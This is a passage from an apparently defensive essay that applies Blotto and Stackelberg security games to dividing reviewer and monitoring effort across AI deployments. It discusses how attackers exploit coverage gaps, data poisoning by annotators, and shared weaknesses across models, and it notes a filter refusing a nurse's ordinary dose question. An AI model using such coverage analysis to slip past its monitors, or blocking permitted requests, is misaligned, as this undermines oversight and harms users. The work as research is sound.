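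The ranges make every target equally attractive to the attacker. One unit of attack on the medical assistant raises the chance of success by 1/4.44, which is worth 10/4.44 = 2.25 to the attacker. The same calculation gives 6/2.67 = 2.25 for the coding agent and 2/0.89 = 2.25 for the chatbot. This plan therefore equalises the attacker's marginal returns, while the best plan against hazards equalised the defender's.

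The Blotto allocation also gives small deployments more effort. If a unit is a forty-hour week, the chatbot gets almost 18 hours on average, compared with about one against hazards. Some of that time comes from the medical assistant, whose share also varies randomly. In one period out of ten, the medical assistant gets less than 0.44 units, the chatbot's average, which a safety manager might struggle to explain to the hospital.

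### When the attacker is stronger

If the attacker has eight units and the defender still has four, the roles reverse. The attacker always strikes every deployment, with up to 8.89 units on the medical assistant. The defender leaves each deployment unprotected half the time and concentrates its effort on the others. Its average allocation is still 2.22, 1.33 and 0.44, but when it protects the medical assistant it uses 4.44 units on average. The expected loss rises to 13.5.

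An attacker with eight units can beat any fixed division of the defender's four units everywhere and take the full value of 18. Concentrating the four units at random saves 4.5 of that on average, even though it leaves a medical system unprotected half the time.

In general, the expected loss is VY/(2X) if the defender is at least as strong as the attacker and V(1 − X/(2Y)) if the defender is weaker. Against an attacker with eight units, each extra unit of defence therefore reduces the expected loss by 1.125 until the defender also has eight. Returns diminish only after that point, whereas in the hazard model they diminished from the first unit.

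### What hard budgets change

In the table, both players' draws for the medical assistant go as high as 4.44 units. The defender has only four units and the attacker has two, so neither can follow this plan if they can never exceed their budget. Kovenock and Roberson prove that in such cases no equilibrium of the Colonel Blotto game has these allocations.

In this example, hard budgets change the advice. An attacker who can never bring more than two units can't beat two units, so the fixed plan of 2, 2, 0 loses only the chatbot, which is worth 2. The defender can't do better by randomising, because the attacker can always attack the chatbot and one of the other two deployments, chosen by a coin toss, and split its two units between them at a random point. Each unit by which a deployment falls short of two then adds at least 1 to the defender's average loss. Covering all three deployments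 with two units each would take six units, and the defender has four, so the total shortfall is at least two and the average loss is at least 2.

However, the fixed plan relies on knowing the attacker's budget almost exactly. With 2.1 units, the attacker could raise the loss from 2 to 12 by putting 2.05 on the medical assistant and the rest on the chatbot. Under the random plan from the General Lotto game, the extra 0.1 units would add only about 0.2 to the expected loss. The random plan therefore has a higher expected loss than the fixed plan if the defender's estimate of the budget is right, but a much lower one if the estimate is slightly too low.

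The two games give closer answers when there are more deployments. Paarporn and Marden consider General Lotto an accurate approximation for about ten or more contests. The answers can match exactly if several deployments share each size of loss. *The Heterogeneous Colonel Blotto Game*, by Schwartz, Loiseau and Sastry, solves the game with hard budgets when there are at least three contests of each value, or more than three if the budgets are very unequal. Suppose a developer has ten medical assistants, ten coding agents and ten shopping chatbots, with 40 units of effort against an attacker's 20. The developer gives the three groups fixed shares of 22.2, 13.3 and 4.4 units and randomises only within each group, for instance by pairing deployments as before. The expected loss is 45 out of 180, or a quarter, as in the table. This may be the most practical version for a large developer, because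 a manager can fix the budget for each type of product and randomise only the weekly rota.

### Attackers with other aims and other uses for their effort

In the games so far, the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. With fixed budgets, only relative values matter, so a thief who can sell what he takes from any deployment for a tenth of the harm done would attack in the same way as a saboteur. But Kovenock and Roberson show that if the two sides rank the deployments differently, perhaps because source code sells better than patient records, the game can have several equilibria with different payoffs. The model then doesn't give the defender a single expected loss. In their example, the budgets are equal and the two sides agree on the value of contests that make up a tenth of the total. In each of the other contests, one side values winning nine times as much as its opponent does.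 They find five equilibria, in which one side wins between 54% and 93% of the total value it places on the contests.

Roberson and Kvasov studied players who can use their effort elsewhere, and the 2010 survey by Kovenock and Roberson gives the result. If each of n contests is worth v to both sides and each unspent unit of effort is worth 1, the weaker side spends at most nv/2. The stronger side spends at most the smaller of nv/2 and √(nvW/2), where W is the weaker side's budget. Within these limits, both sides play as they would in the ordinary Blotto game.

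Suppose the developer again has ten equal deployments and 20 units, the attacker has 10 units, and each deployment is worth 3. The attacker still uses all 10 units, but the developer uses only about 12.2 and accepts an expected loss of about 12.2. If both sides had to use everything, the expected loss would be 7.5, so the developer would use 7.8 more units to reduce its expected loss by 4.7. If each deployment were worth only 1, each side would use five units, and the attacker would use its other five elsewhere.

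This version probably describes many attackers on AI systems better than one with a fixed budget, because a criminal group can rent more computing power or turn to another company's products. In this version, adding valuable deployments can attract more attack effort, whereas in the ordinary game it only spreads the same effort more thinly.

### When luck decides

The case for randomising depends on the rule that the larger effort wins outright. In 1958 Friedman solved a version in which a side that puts in x units of effort against an opponent's y wins with probability x/(x + y), as if each unit were a lottery ticket.

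Both sides then use fixed plans and divide their effort in proportion to the losses, according to the survey by Kovenock and Roberson. In the running example, the defender always assigns 2.22, 1.33 and 0.44 units, which were only averages before. The attacker wins each deployment with probability 2/(4 + 2), or one third, and the expected loss is 6. Luck helps the weaker side. When the attacker has eight units, the defender is weaker, and the expected loss is 12 under this rule, compared with 13.5 when the larger effort wins outright.

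Proportional sharing was slightly worse than the greedy plan against hazards, but it is an equilibrium strategy under this rule. If attacks work like lotteries, a manager who prefers proportional sharing for its simplicity has another reason to use it.

### When one breach loses everything

So far, the loss from each deployment has been separate from the others. But if the shopping chatbot holds a password to the hospital's database, an attacker who beats any one deployment gets everything. Game theorists call this a weakest-link objective for the defender.

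Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn (2026), in *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game*, restate the known solution for budgets that hold on average. Let α = nY/X, the attacker's strength relative to the defender's after multiplying it by the number of targets. The probability that the defender keeps every deployment safe is

1 − α/2 if α ≤ 1, and 1/(2α) if α > 1.

In the example, α = 3 × 2/4 = 1.5, so the defender succeeds with probability one third. If a breach causes the full loss of 18, the expected loss is 12, compared with 4.5 for separate deployments.

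The attacker now picks one deployment at random and puts its whole budget into it. The defender draws one random amount and gives it to each of the three deployments, so the chatbot gets as much effort as the medical assistant. With these budgets, that amount is zero in one period out of three and between zero and four units in the others.

The budget needed grows in proportion to the number of deployments. Against an attacker with one unit, a defender of 11,900 connected deployments needs 11,900 units for an even chance of keeping them all safe and 119,000 units for a 95% chance. Few defenders could supply that many units, so cutting the connections is more useful. Removing the password from the chatbot, and any similar link between the other two, would reduce the expected loss in the example from 12 to 4.5 with no extra monitoring.

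Whether the attacker concentrates on a single target also depends on the winning rule. Clark and Konrad combined the weakest-link objective with the lottery rule. Kovenock and Roberson report that, in this case, the attacker spends the same amount on every target at once if the defender has enough at stake, because each attempt is another chance to succeed. A defender who sees probes everywhere may therefore be facing one attacker who needs to breach only one target.

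Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn add several kinds of defensive resource that differ in how well they work against phishing, malware and other types of attack. They find the exact value of that game for two types of attack, and upper and lower bounds on the value for more than two.

### Finding the equilibrium by computer

Most real cases won't match a formula, so the defender needs an algorithm. *Colonel Blotto with Battlefield Games* (Afiouni, Černý et al., AAAI 2026) studies a game with two levels. The players first divide their soldiers among battlefields, then play a smaller game on each one, with payoffs that depend on how many soldiers are there. For an AI defender, the smaller game might be choosing which conversations to read once a reviewer has been assigned to a deployment.

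If soldiers come in whole units and the losses add up, an equilibrium always exists, and a computer can find it in time that grows polynomially with the size of the game. Afiouni and colleagues compared linear programming with a learning method, in which two simulated players adjust their strategies over many rounds until neither could gain much by changing. With 35 battlefields and armies of 125 and 70, linear programming took about 4,800 seconds and the learning method took 121. With 50 battlefields and armies of 200 and 100, the learning method took 9,500 seconds, while linear programming had not finished after 26,000.

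The problem therefore takes far more computation to solve when the opponent reacts than weapon-target assignment does, and a developer with thousands of deployments would have to group them before solving it.

Afiouni and colleagues show that an equilibrium may not exist if the payoff is the result on the worst battlefield and both sides divide whole soldiers. The defender can still calculate the plan with the best guaranteed result. If only the defender divides soldiers, an equilibrium exists with the same payoff, and a computer can again find it in polynomial time.

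### How well the game fits attacks on AI

Attackers don't publish their budgets, but a defender who is confident of being the stronger side doesn't need to estimate them. In the General Lotto solution, the stronger side's plan depends only on its own budget and the losses. A weaker defender does need an estimate of the attacker's budget to decide how often to give a deployment no effort and how much to concentrate on the others. Researchers have begun to study this problem, for example in *A General Lotto game with asymmetric budget uncertainty* (2021), where one side lacks full information about the budgets.

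The assumption that all attacks draw on a single budget is more doubtful. A hundred people who each spend an hour attacking a chatbot may achieve less than one attacker with a hundred hours, because an hour each may not be enough to overcome the defence. The Blotto game also assumes that each unit of attack is used up on one deployment, but a malicious prompt that works on one deployment may work on every other deployment of the same AI model.

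To tell which effort is larger, the defender must also measure both on the same scale. The British red team got past a chatbot's safeguards in six hours, but the developer had surely spent far more hours on them. Suppose one hour of attack offsets ten hours of defence. The defender's four units in the running example then count as 0.4 against the attacker's two, and the expected loss is 16.2 instead of 4.5. The result depends so heavily on this exchange rate that a defender should try to measure it before using the model to set a budget.

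The outright-win rule seems too all-or-nothing for language models. Their answers are partly random, so an attack that fails once may succeed when repeated. Something like the lottery rule is probably more accurate, and under that rule a steady proportional split of effort works better than a random one.

Blotto games also suit monitoring better than red-teaming, because they require effort that is easy to move each week. Reviewer hours meet this requirement, but repairs don't, since a flaw that a red team fixed in March is normally still fixed in April.

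Experiments with human players can't settle these questions. Chowdhury, Kovenock and Sheremeta published *An experimental investigation of Colonel Blotto games* in 2013, and Schwartz and colleagues mention a Facebook application on which people played the game against friends and strangers. These experiments can test whether people randomise as the theory predicts. But the rules of the game fix the budgets and determine who wins, and an AI defender doesn't know either of these.

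In a Blotto game, each side chooses its allocation without seeing the other's. That assumption fits a reviewer's hidden choice of conversations better than a filter that attackers can probe. Paarporn and Marden describe a version of General Lotto in which the defender commits effort publicly before the attacker moves. The best public division is still proportional to the losses, but in the running example, a defender who publicly commits all four units faces an expected loss of 9, twice the 4.5 of a defender who keeps the allocation hidden.

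## Security games for attackers who observe the defence

When a defender publicly commits effort in the General Lotto game, the attacker sees exactly how much is at each deployment. Attackers often learn less. Someone who watches a company for months may learn that a reviewer checks the medical assistant about six days in ten, but not where the reviewer will be tomorrow. Stackelberg security games model this kind of observation. The economist Heinrich von Stackelberg introduced games of this form to study two competing firms, one of which moves first.

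### The game

*Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009) models a defender with m inspectors and an attacker. The defender moves first, choosing for each deployment i a coverage cᵢ, the probability that an inspector is there. Each coverage is at most 1, and they sum to at most m. The attacker observes these probabilities, but not which deployments will have inspectors that day, and then strikes one deployment. The payoffs depend only on which deployment the attacker strikes and whether an inspector is there, so an inspector at the bank does not affect the payoffs from an attack on the hospital.

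Suppose the defender of the running example has one inspector instead of four units of effort, the inspector stops any attack on the deployment they are watching, and the game is zero-sum. An attack on deployment i then causes an expected loss of (1 − cᵢ)vᵢ. The attacker picks the deployment where this is largest, so the defender chooses the coverage to

minimise maxᵢ (1 − cᵢ)vᵢ, subject to Σᵢ cᵢ ≤ 1.

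An inspector who always watches the medical assistant leaves the coding agent open to an attack that causes a loss of 6. Kiekintveld and colleagues cite a general result that committing to a fixed strategy can hurt the player who moves first, but committing to a mixed strategy never does.

### Raising coverage until targets are equally attractive

Their algorithm, ORIGAMI, finds the best coverage by starting with the most attractive target and working down. In the example:

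1. The medical assistant is worth 10 to the attacker, and the next target, the coding agent, is worth 6. Coverage of 0.4 reduces the medical assistant's expected value to 6 and leaves 0.6 of an inspector.
2. To bring both down to 2, the value of the shopping chatbot, the defender would need coverage of 0.8 and 0.67. That is 1.47 inspectors, more than the defender has.
3. The defender therefore divides the remaining 0.6 so that the two values fall together. A point of coverage removes 10 from one value and 6 from the other, so the medical assistant gets 0.225 and the coding agent 0.375.

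The final coverage is 0.625, 0.375 and 0, and an attack on either of the first two deployments causes an expected loss of 3.75. No plan can lower the largest expected loss further, because that would take more coverage on both deployments and the inspector has no time left. A formula gives the same answer. If u is the largest expected loss the defender will accept, every deployment with vᵢ above u needs coverage of 1 − u/vᵢ, and the defender lowers u until the required coverage uses all the available inspection time.

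| Plan | Medical assistant | Coding agent | Shopping chatbot | Worst expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the medical assistant | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Equal coverage | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 6.67 |
| In proportion to value | 0.556 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 4.44 |
| ORIGAMI | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 | 3.75 |

Randomising without regard to value is worse here than not randomising. Coverage in proportion to value is much better, but it wastes a ninth of the inspector's time on a chatbot that the attacker would not choose anyway. In *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police*, Jain, Tsai and colleagues (2010) object to such weighting because it ignores how an intelligent attacker responds. With two inspectors, the chatbot does get some coverage (0.35), and the worst expected loss falls to 1.30.

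Reviewers of AI systems miss some attacks, which changes how coverage should be split. If the inspector stops only half of the attacks on the deployment they are watching, the best coverage becomes 0.875 for the medical assistant and 0.125 for the coding agent, with a loss of 5.63 at each. Most of the inspector's time now goes on reducing the medical assistant's loss to match the coding agent's.

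Working with coverage also keeps the computation small. Ten inspectors can cover 10 of 100 targets in about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways, but a coverage plan needs only 100 numbers, one for each target. Kiekintveld and colleagues prove that every such plan has a random rota that achieves it if every inspector can go to any target. This can fail when inspectors must follow fixed routes. For example, if a single inspector must visit either targets 1 and 2 or targets 2 and 3, no rota can cover targets 1 and 3 half the time each without also covering target 2.

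### Hazards and adversaries compared

The same inspector should work differently against hazards than against an attacker. If each of the three deployments will fail unless the inspector is there, the best plan is to watch the medical assistant all the time, for a total loss of 6 + 2 = 8. The ORIGAMI plan would lose 3.75 + 3.75 + 2 = 9.5. In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) found this contrast for problems in which loss falls linearly with effort. The defender should concentrate effort on the highest-impact sites when the risk is a matter of chance, and spread it to protect the most vulnerable sites when an opponent chooses the target. Sharing effort in proportion, which they describe as common practice, is not best in either case.

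The contrast between defending against hazards and defending against attackers is less simple when effort has diminishing returns, because the best plan against hazards then spreads effort too. When each unit of effort halved the chance of failure at the deployment that received it, the best plan against hazards left the same loss at all three deployments. An attacker who sees that plan has no reason to prefer one target over another, so it is also the best plan against an attacker.

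The plans differ when effort is more effective on some deployments than on others. Suppose halving the risk on the coding agent takes two units of effort instead of one. Deployment i now fails with probability 2^(−kᵢxᵢ), where k is 1, 0.5 and 1, and the hazard rates are still equal.

| Aim | Medical assistant | Coding agent | Shopping chatbot | Total loss | Worst single loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
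| Lowest total loss (hazards) | 2.45 | 1.42 | 0.13 | 7.33 | 3.66 |
| Lowest worst loss (adversary) | 1.82 | 2.18 | 0 | 7.65 | 2.82 |

When a unit of effort becomes less effective on the coding agent, the hazard plan gives that deployment less effort, but the adversary plan gives it more. The attacker targets the deployment with the largest remaining loss, and the defender can lower that loss only by working on that deployment, even if each unit lowers it only slightly. If a unit were only a quarter as effective on the coding agent, the hazard plan would give it 0.57 units and the adversary plan 2.61.

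This can be a poor use of people's time, because improving a deployment that hardly responds to effort takes most of the budget and still leaves the worst loss high. It may be better to reduce what an attacker can gain there. Limiting the coding agent's permissions so that a failure causes a loss of 3 instead of 6 would cut the worst loss from 2.82 to 1.83 with the same four units of effort.

A defender who doesn't know which threat to expect can compare the losses from choosing the wrong plan. Using the adversary plan against hazards raises the total loss by about 4%, while using the hazard plan against an adversary raises the worst loss by 30%. If there will be one strike, and a chance strike is equally likely to hit any of the three deployments, the adversary plan is better unless the strike is more than 89% likely to be a chance one.

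Shan and Zhuang made this comparison in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers* (2013), using a $675 million American counter-terrorism budget and 47 urban areas. In their model, effort reduced the chance of a successful attack exponentially, as in the example. The strategic attacker struck where the expected loss was highest, and the non-strategic attacker chose at random among the few most valuable cities or among all 47. At the actual budget, planning for a strategic attacker gave the lower expected loss whenever the chance of facing a non-strategic one was below 73%. This threshold stayed above 58% for every budget they tried up to $2 billion, though they acknowledge it can fall below half in extreme cases. Actual spending followed neither plan, as New York received 7% of the money but had 52% of the expected property losses.

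These thresholds depend on counting one attack against one accident. An AI developer may see thousands of accidental failures for each deliberate attack, in which case the hazard plan could still be better. Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, analyses threats with both deliberate and non-deliberate components, such as disease, which may come from a bioterrorist or a natural outbreak. A developer's monitoring team faces a similar mix, since a patient record may leak through theft or a bug.

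The hazard plan is also the right one against an attacker who can strike every deployment at once. This attacker doesn't have to choose a target, so the losses add up, and the single inspector should stay with the medical assistant. This model may describe attacks with reusable prompts better than the security game does. The security game fits best where each attack needs preparation, such as forging documents that a particular bank's assistant will read.

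### What airports, air marshals and the Coast Guard measured

Security agencies have used these games for years. Police at Los Angeles International Airport adopted a program called ARMOR in August 2007 to randomise road checkpoints and the routes of dog patrols. By January 2009, according to Jain and colleagues, police had inspected 285,589 vehicles at these checkpoints. The Federal Air Marshal Service, which puts armed officers on commercial flights, began using a related program, IRIS, on a limited basis for international flights in October 2009. These programs appeal to agencies partly because people who try to invent random schedules easily fall into patterns.

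The Coast Guard has used a third program, PROTECT, to schedule patrols in the port of Boston since April 2011. *A Deployed Quantal Response-Based Patrol Planning System for the U.S. Coast Guard* (An, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2013) reports that the Coast Guard judged the Boston deployment a success and was evaluating the system in New York. The paper's writers either worked for the Coast Guard or had developed the system, so this was not an outside assessment. The evaluation compared the program's schedules with those made by people, and a team looked at the patrols from an attacker's point of view before and after PROTECT was introduced.

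This evidence shows that agencies can run random schedules day after day and chose to keep them. It is much weaker evidence that the schedules prevented attacks. The number of vehicles inspected measures activity, and attacks on any one airport or port are so rare that a few years without one would be likely under almost any schedule.

Kim and colleagues write that security games have saved the US government more than $100 million. They take the figure from two benefit-cost studies from 2020, a retrospective analysis of security and cost-saving technologies and an assessment of homeland security research for the Coast Guard. Any such estimate compares what happened with what would have happened without the software. The comparison is fairly solid if the saving is in boat hours or staff time, but if it includes attacks that never took place, someone had to assume how likely those attacks were.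 The figure is therefore weak evidence of how much harm similar schedules would prevent in AI systems.

AI defenders could get better evidence than the airports did. People try to misuse popular chatbots often enough that a developer could randomly assign different review schedules to similar products and compare how many attacks succeed.

### Choosing protections for a computer network

Cyber security is closer to AI than airport security is, and it adds a cost that the inspector example leaves out. In *Comparing Decision Support Approaches for Cyber Security Investment*, Fielder, Panaousis and colleagues (2015) compared three ways for a small company to spend its security budget. Their case study covered seven types of protection, such as malware defences and limits on administrator rights, and twelve software weaknesses. They judged each plan by the expected damage at the weakest target.

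The first method treated the whole problem as a single game in which the defender randomises among sets of protections that fit the budget. The second, a knapsack method, picked the best fixed set of protections within the budget. The third, a hybrid, solved a small game for each protection and used the knapsack method to choose among the solutions.

When protections had no indirect costs, the full game was never worse than the other two methods. But protections can also slow staff down or tempt them to work around the rules. When Fielder and colleagues included these indirect costs, the full game generally protected the weakest target better on small budgets. The hybrid did better on larger budgets because it weighed the inconvenience of each protection separately, while the other methods left out protections that the budget would have covered. These results come from simulations, using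 damage and cost figures that the researchers derived from public lists of weaknesses or set themselves.

AI safeguards have similar side effects. A filter that blocks dangerous medical advice may also refuse a nurse's ordinary question about a dose, and after enough refusals the nurse may switch to an unapproved chatbot. A developer who ignores these effects when deciding how much to filter will filter too much.

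Fielder and colleagues also found the full game's solution hard to put into practice. At a budget of 18, when every protection at its highest level would cost 82, it mixed four packages with probabilities of 0.23, 0.355, 0.413 and 0.001. A company can't decide at random each day whether to install a firewall, so they suggest treating the probability as a share of devices and putting the firewall on the most important 23%. This is practical, but an attacker who learns which devices have the firewall can avoid them. An attacker who knows an inspector's probabilities still doesn't know where the inspector is today, so security games suit reviewers and audits better than installed software.

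### The proposal for AI

Kim and colleagues propose security games for three stages in the life of an AI model. Their paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments.

At the training stage, the attackers are people who corrupt data. Developers train models partly on human judgements of which of two answers is better, often bought from large crowds of annotators. Kim and colleagues cite research in which corrupting 1–5% of such data noticeably changed a model's answers. In their game, the developer commits to a random auditing policy, and a dishonest annotator who knows the policy then chooses which judgements to corrupt. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an annotator would rarely know the whole policy, but annotators can often learn which samples tend to get a second check. Assuming full knowledge is meant to be cautious, since a policy that works against a fully informed annotator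 should also work against one who knows only part of it.

Auditing an annotator may be easier than guarding an airport, because the annotator has to corrupt many judgements. Suppose 100 of 10,000 judgements are corrupt. A random check of 3% of them has about a 95% chance of including at least one corrupt judgement. But corrupt judgements are hard to recognise. If the auditor notices only one in ten of those checked, the chance of catching the annotator drops to about 26%.

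At the evaluation stage, the targets are fields of use such as medicine and law, and the inspectors are human experts or weaker AI models. Solving the game sets how much review each field gets, and the inspectors then attack the model with ordinary red-teaming methods. This is close to the inspector example, and it looks like the most usable part of the proposal because it needs only a rough value for each field and a random rota. A developer could try it within a few weeks.

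The deployment stage assigns tasks to models when the most reliable one is too slow or expensive to use everywhere. An attack here means either a malicious prompt or a failure on a task given to a less capable model. A mixed strategy would send some medical questions to the weaker model at random. Randomising makes sense against someone trying to reach the weaker model, but most patients asking about a dose are not attackers, and a hospital would have good reason to insist on the better model every time.

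Kim and colleagues acknowledge several difficulties. To set the payoffs for an audit, a developer must estimate how much each piece of data changes the model's behaviour. Annotators may also collude, and the data keep changing. Human reviewers and AI reviewers make different kinds of mistakes, and no common framework yet describes both as inspectors. Many tasks chain several steps and tools together, so it is unclear what counts as one target. Developers have few records from which to learn how attackers choose. They also have to discover each model's weaknesses while it is in use, across an open-ended range of tasks.

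An airport has a fixed list of terminals and can quickly assign a value to each. An AI developer can list its customers, but not everything its model might do for them. The method should therefore work better for dividing reviewers among known products than for searching for unknown kinds of failure.

### When to publish coverage and when to hide it

The inspector must always keep the day's draw secret, but whether to publish the probabilities depends on what the attacker wants. In a zero-sum game, publishing them does no harm, because the inspector's probabilities of 0.625 and 0.375 limit the expected loss to 3.75 even if the attacker knows them.

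Publishing can help if the attacker also has something to lose. Suppose the attacker loses 5 if the inspector catches them, while the defender's losses stay the same. Coverage of 0.556, 0.395 and 0.049 now makes the three deployments equally attractive, each worth 1.66 to the attacker. The defender would much rather the attacker chose the chatbot, because the expected loss is 1.90 there and 4.44 for the medical assistant. Moving about one percentage point of coverage from the chatbot to the other two is enough to make the chatbot the attacker's first choice. If the attacker couldn't observe the coverage, the defender couldn't steer them this way, and the equilibrium loss would be 2.61.

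Many people who attack AI systems risk losing only a free account, so the penalty for being caught may be close to zero. Low coverage also makes deterrence harder. If 36 inspectors each watched one of 11,900 equally valuable deployments, coverage would be 0.3%, and the penalty would have to be about 330 times the gain to make an attack unprofitable. Deterring an attacker from one firm may also only send them to another.

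Hiding the number of inspectors can also help. In *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games*, Guo, An and colleagues describe a police station that has either one or two patrols each day, with equal probability. Two of its three districts are worth 12 each to an attacker, and the third is worth 2.

If the police reveal how many patrols they have, they lose 6 on weak days and 1.5 on strong days. If they always show only one patrol, the attacker can't tell the days apart. On strong days, the police cover both valuable districts completely. The attacker still prefers to attack one of those districts, because the average gain there across both kinds of day is 3, so the police lose 6 on weak days and nothing on strong days.

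Guo and colleagues prove that having the option to hide inspectors this way never hurts the defender in a zero-sum game. The advantage can disappear when the game is not zero-sum. If the police gain 8 by catching someone in the lower-value district, they do better on strong days by revealing both patrols, which draws the attacker there.

A developer could hide its reviewer numbers just as easily, but the example assumes that the attacker attacks only once. An attacker who can open new accounts and try again every day would soon learn which days were strong.

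Extra effort can reveal a weakness. In the earlier comparison, the coding agent got 2.18 units because it was hard to protect, and an attacker who didn't know this could infer it from the extra reviewers. Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, finds that when an extra unit of effort helps no more at the vulnerable sites than elsewhere, keeping the weakness secret usually matters more than addressing it. The defender should then allocate effort as if it did not know which sites were weak. If extra effort helps more at the vulnerable sites, protecting them may be worth the risk of exposing them. For AI, this favours repairs attackers can't see, such as a quiet change to an agent's permissions, over a visible new filter on the one product that needs it.

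### Attackers who make mistakes

Real attackers misjudge both coverage and value. PROTECT uses a quantal response model, in which attackers choose better targets more often but not always. In a common version, an attacker chooses a target with probability proportional to e^(su), where u is the target's expected value to the attacker and s measures how reliably the attacker picks the best one. With s = 1 and the inspector's coverage of 0.625, 0.375 and 0, the attacker picks each of the first two deployments 46% of the time and the chatbot 8%. The expected loss is 3.61, compared with 3.75 for a perfect attacker.

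Under that plan, the expected loss is at most 3.75 even if attackers make mistakes or have unusual motives. A thief who cares only about source code will always attack the coding agent, where the expected loss is still 3.75. A defender who knows how attackers err can do better. If attackers chose among the three deployments completely at random, keeping the inspector at the medical assistant would reduce the expected loss to 2.67, but a single well-informed attacker would then attack the coding agent and cause the full loss of 6.

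The published plan that steers attackers towards the chatbot is more fragile because it gives them only a slight reason to prefer that target. A small misjudgement could send them to the medical assistant and raise the expected loss from about 1.9 to 4.4. A developer with little data on its attackers should probably prefer the plan that limits the worst loss, and try steering only after it has evidence from its logs that attackers respond to coverage.

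## Weaknesses and safeguards shared by many deployments

The allocation models so far treat deployments as separate targets, but deployments that run on the same AI model can share weaknesses and safeguards.

### How deployments come to share weaknesses

Deployments share weaknesses most directly when they use the same model. A thousand companies that build on one model all inherit whatever its training failed to prevent, and their own instructions and tools may not make up for it. Different models can share weaknesses too, which Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) call a vulnerability monoculture in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*. They compare it to a network of computers that all run the same software, where a single exploit can work on every machine. They attribute it to overlapping training data, very similar designs and widely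 used training recipes.

An attacker can affect many models before deployment by planting harmful text where several developers will collect it for training. In October 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, working with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, reported that this kind of data poisoning may be easier than researchers had believed.

Distillation can also link models from different suppliers. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher", which is much cheaper than training the student from scratch. DeepSeek, for example, used its R1 model to train versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues cite research in which students picked up traits that nobody could see in the training data. A bank that buys from two suppliers to spread its risk may therefore be using two students of the same teacher without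 knowing it.

Deployments of unrelated models can also share a weakness because they share a supplier. If a hospital and a bank buy the same monitoring filter, an input that gets past it at one will probably get past it at the other. The attacker does not need a connection between the two deployments, such as a stored password, as they would in a weakest-link contest.

### A common failure in the running example

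Let q be the probability of a common failure that defeats every local safeguard during the period. If it happens, the defender loses V, the total value of all the deployments. Otherwise the defender loses L, the residual loss after local effort. The expected loss is

qV + (1 − q)L = L + q(V − L).

Local effort prevents a loss of V − L, and a common failure restores all of that loss. In the running example, V is 18 and L is 6 with four units of local effort, so the expected loss is 6 + 12q.

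Suppose one unit of shared effort, such as a week of safety training for the common model, halves q. The defender should take that unit from the coding agent, whose second unit prevents the least loss, only 1.5. L then rises to 7.5, and the expected loss becomes 7.5 + (q/2)(18 − 7.5) = 7.5 + 5.25q. The two plans are equally good when 6.75q = 1.5, or q ≈ 0.22. The defender should move one unit to the shared safeguard if q is higher than that, and keep all four units local if it is lower.

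| Chance of common failure (q) | Four local units | Three local, one shared | Two local, two shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.2 | 8.03 | 10.2 |
| 0.3 | 9.6 | 9.08 | 10.6 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 10.13 | 11 |
| 0.8 | 15.6 | 11.7 | 11.6 |

A second unit of shared effort is worthwhile only if q is above about 0.77, and a third is never worthwhile. Shared effort helps by preventing a common failure from defeating local safeguards, so it adds little when few of those safeguards remain.

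This result depends heavily on the assumption that a deployment that receives no effort is certain to fail. That assumption did not affect how to divide local effort, but it matters here. If each deployment instead starts with a one-in-five chance of failing on its own, and a common failure still brings down all three, the loss is 1.2 with four local units and 1.5 with three. The break-even value of q drops from 22% to 3.5%. Most real deployments work most of the time, so a common failure would add more loss than the original numbers suggest.

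### As deployments multiply

A shared unit of effort protects every deployment, rather than just one as a local unit does. The table shows the break-even point for many copies of the same three deployments, with a budget that grows in proportion to the number of copies.

| Deployments | Units of effort | Break-even q for the first shared unit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 22% |
| 30 | 40 | 2.5% |
| 300 | 400 | 0.25% |
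| 3,000 | 4,000 | 0.025% |

With 3,000 deployments, the first unit of effort spent on shared safeguards is worthwhile if the chance of a shared failure is above one in 4,000. A developer of a popular model could hardly be confident that its own risk is lower.

Shared work doesn't necessarily deserve most of the budget. With 3,000 deployments and q at 0.2, the defender should move only ten of the 4,000 units to it. Those ten reduce the expected loss from 8,400 to about 6,020, and an eleventh would reduce it by less than if it stayed with individual deployments. But safety training is unlikely to halve a risk ten times in a row with the same effort each time. If each shared unit cut q by only 1%, the defender should move about 270 units, so less effective work can deserve more effort, as it did with the coding agent that was hard to protect.

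If the budget stays at four units while the number of deployments grows to 30, the original assumption that every deployment starts out certain to fail gives an odd result. Four local units prevent so little of the total loss that the break-even point rises to 40%. If each deployment instead starts with a one-in-five chance of failure, the break-even point falls to 1.3%.

### Hardening targets or guarding the border

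Counter-terrorism planners face a similar choice. In *Trade-offs between target hardening and overarching protection*, Haphuriwat and Bier (2011) compare measures that protect a single site with measures that protect every site, such as border security, public health, emergency response and intelligence. They write that planners can fairly easily choose which sites to harden, but find it difficult to compare a stronger fence with a lower chance that someone smuggles a weapon across the border. Their model divides a budget between the two kinds of protection, and they apply it to natural disasters as well as deliberate attacks. In a case study of critical assets in Wisconsin, the model's best plan was in some cases substantially better than the historical budget.

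A weapon smuggled past border security still has to get past the guards at its target, whereas a failure of the shared unit in the running example bypasses local safeguards altogether. When an attack has to beat both layers and the n deployments are equally valuable, halving the risk at the shared layer does as much good as halving it at every deployment. Improving the shared layer is the better choice if halving the risk there costs less than doing so at all n deployments. A filter on all of a developer's traffic could therefore cost thousands of times as much as one customer's local check and still be worth it.

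A filter that covers both the hospital and the bank also gives an attacker no reason to switch between them, though the attacker might still move to another developer's model.

### Evidence from a prompt injection competition

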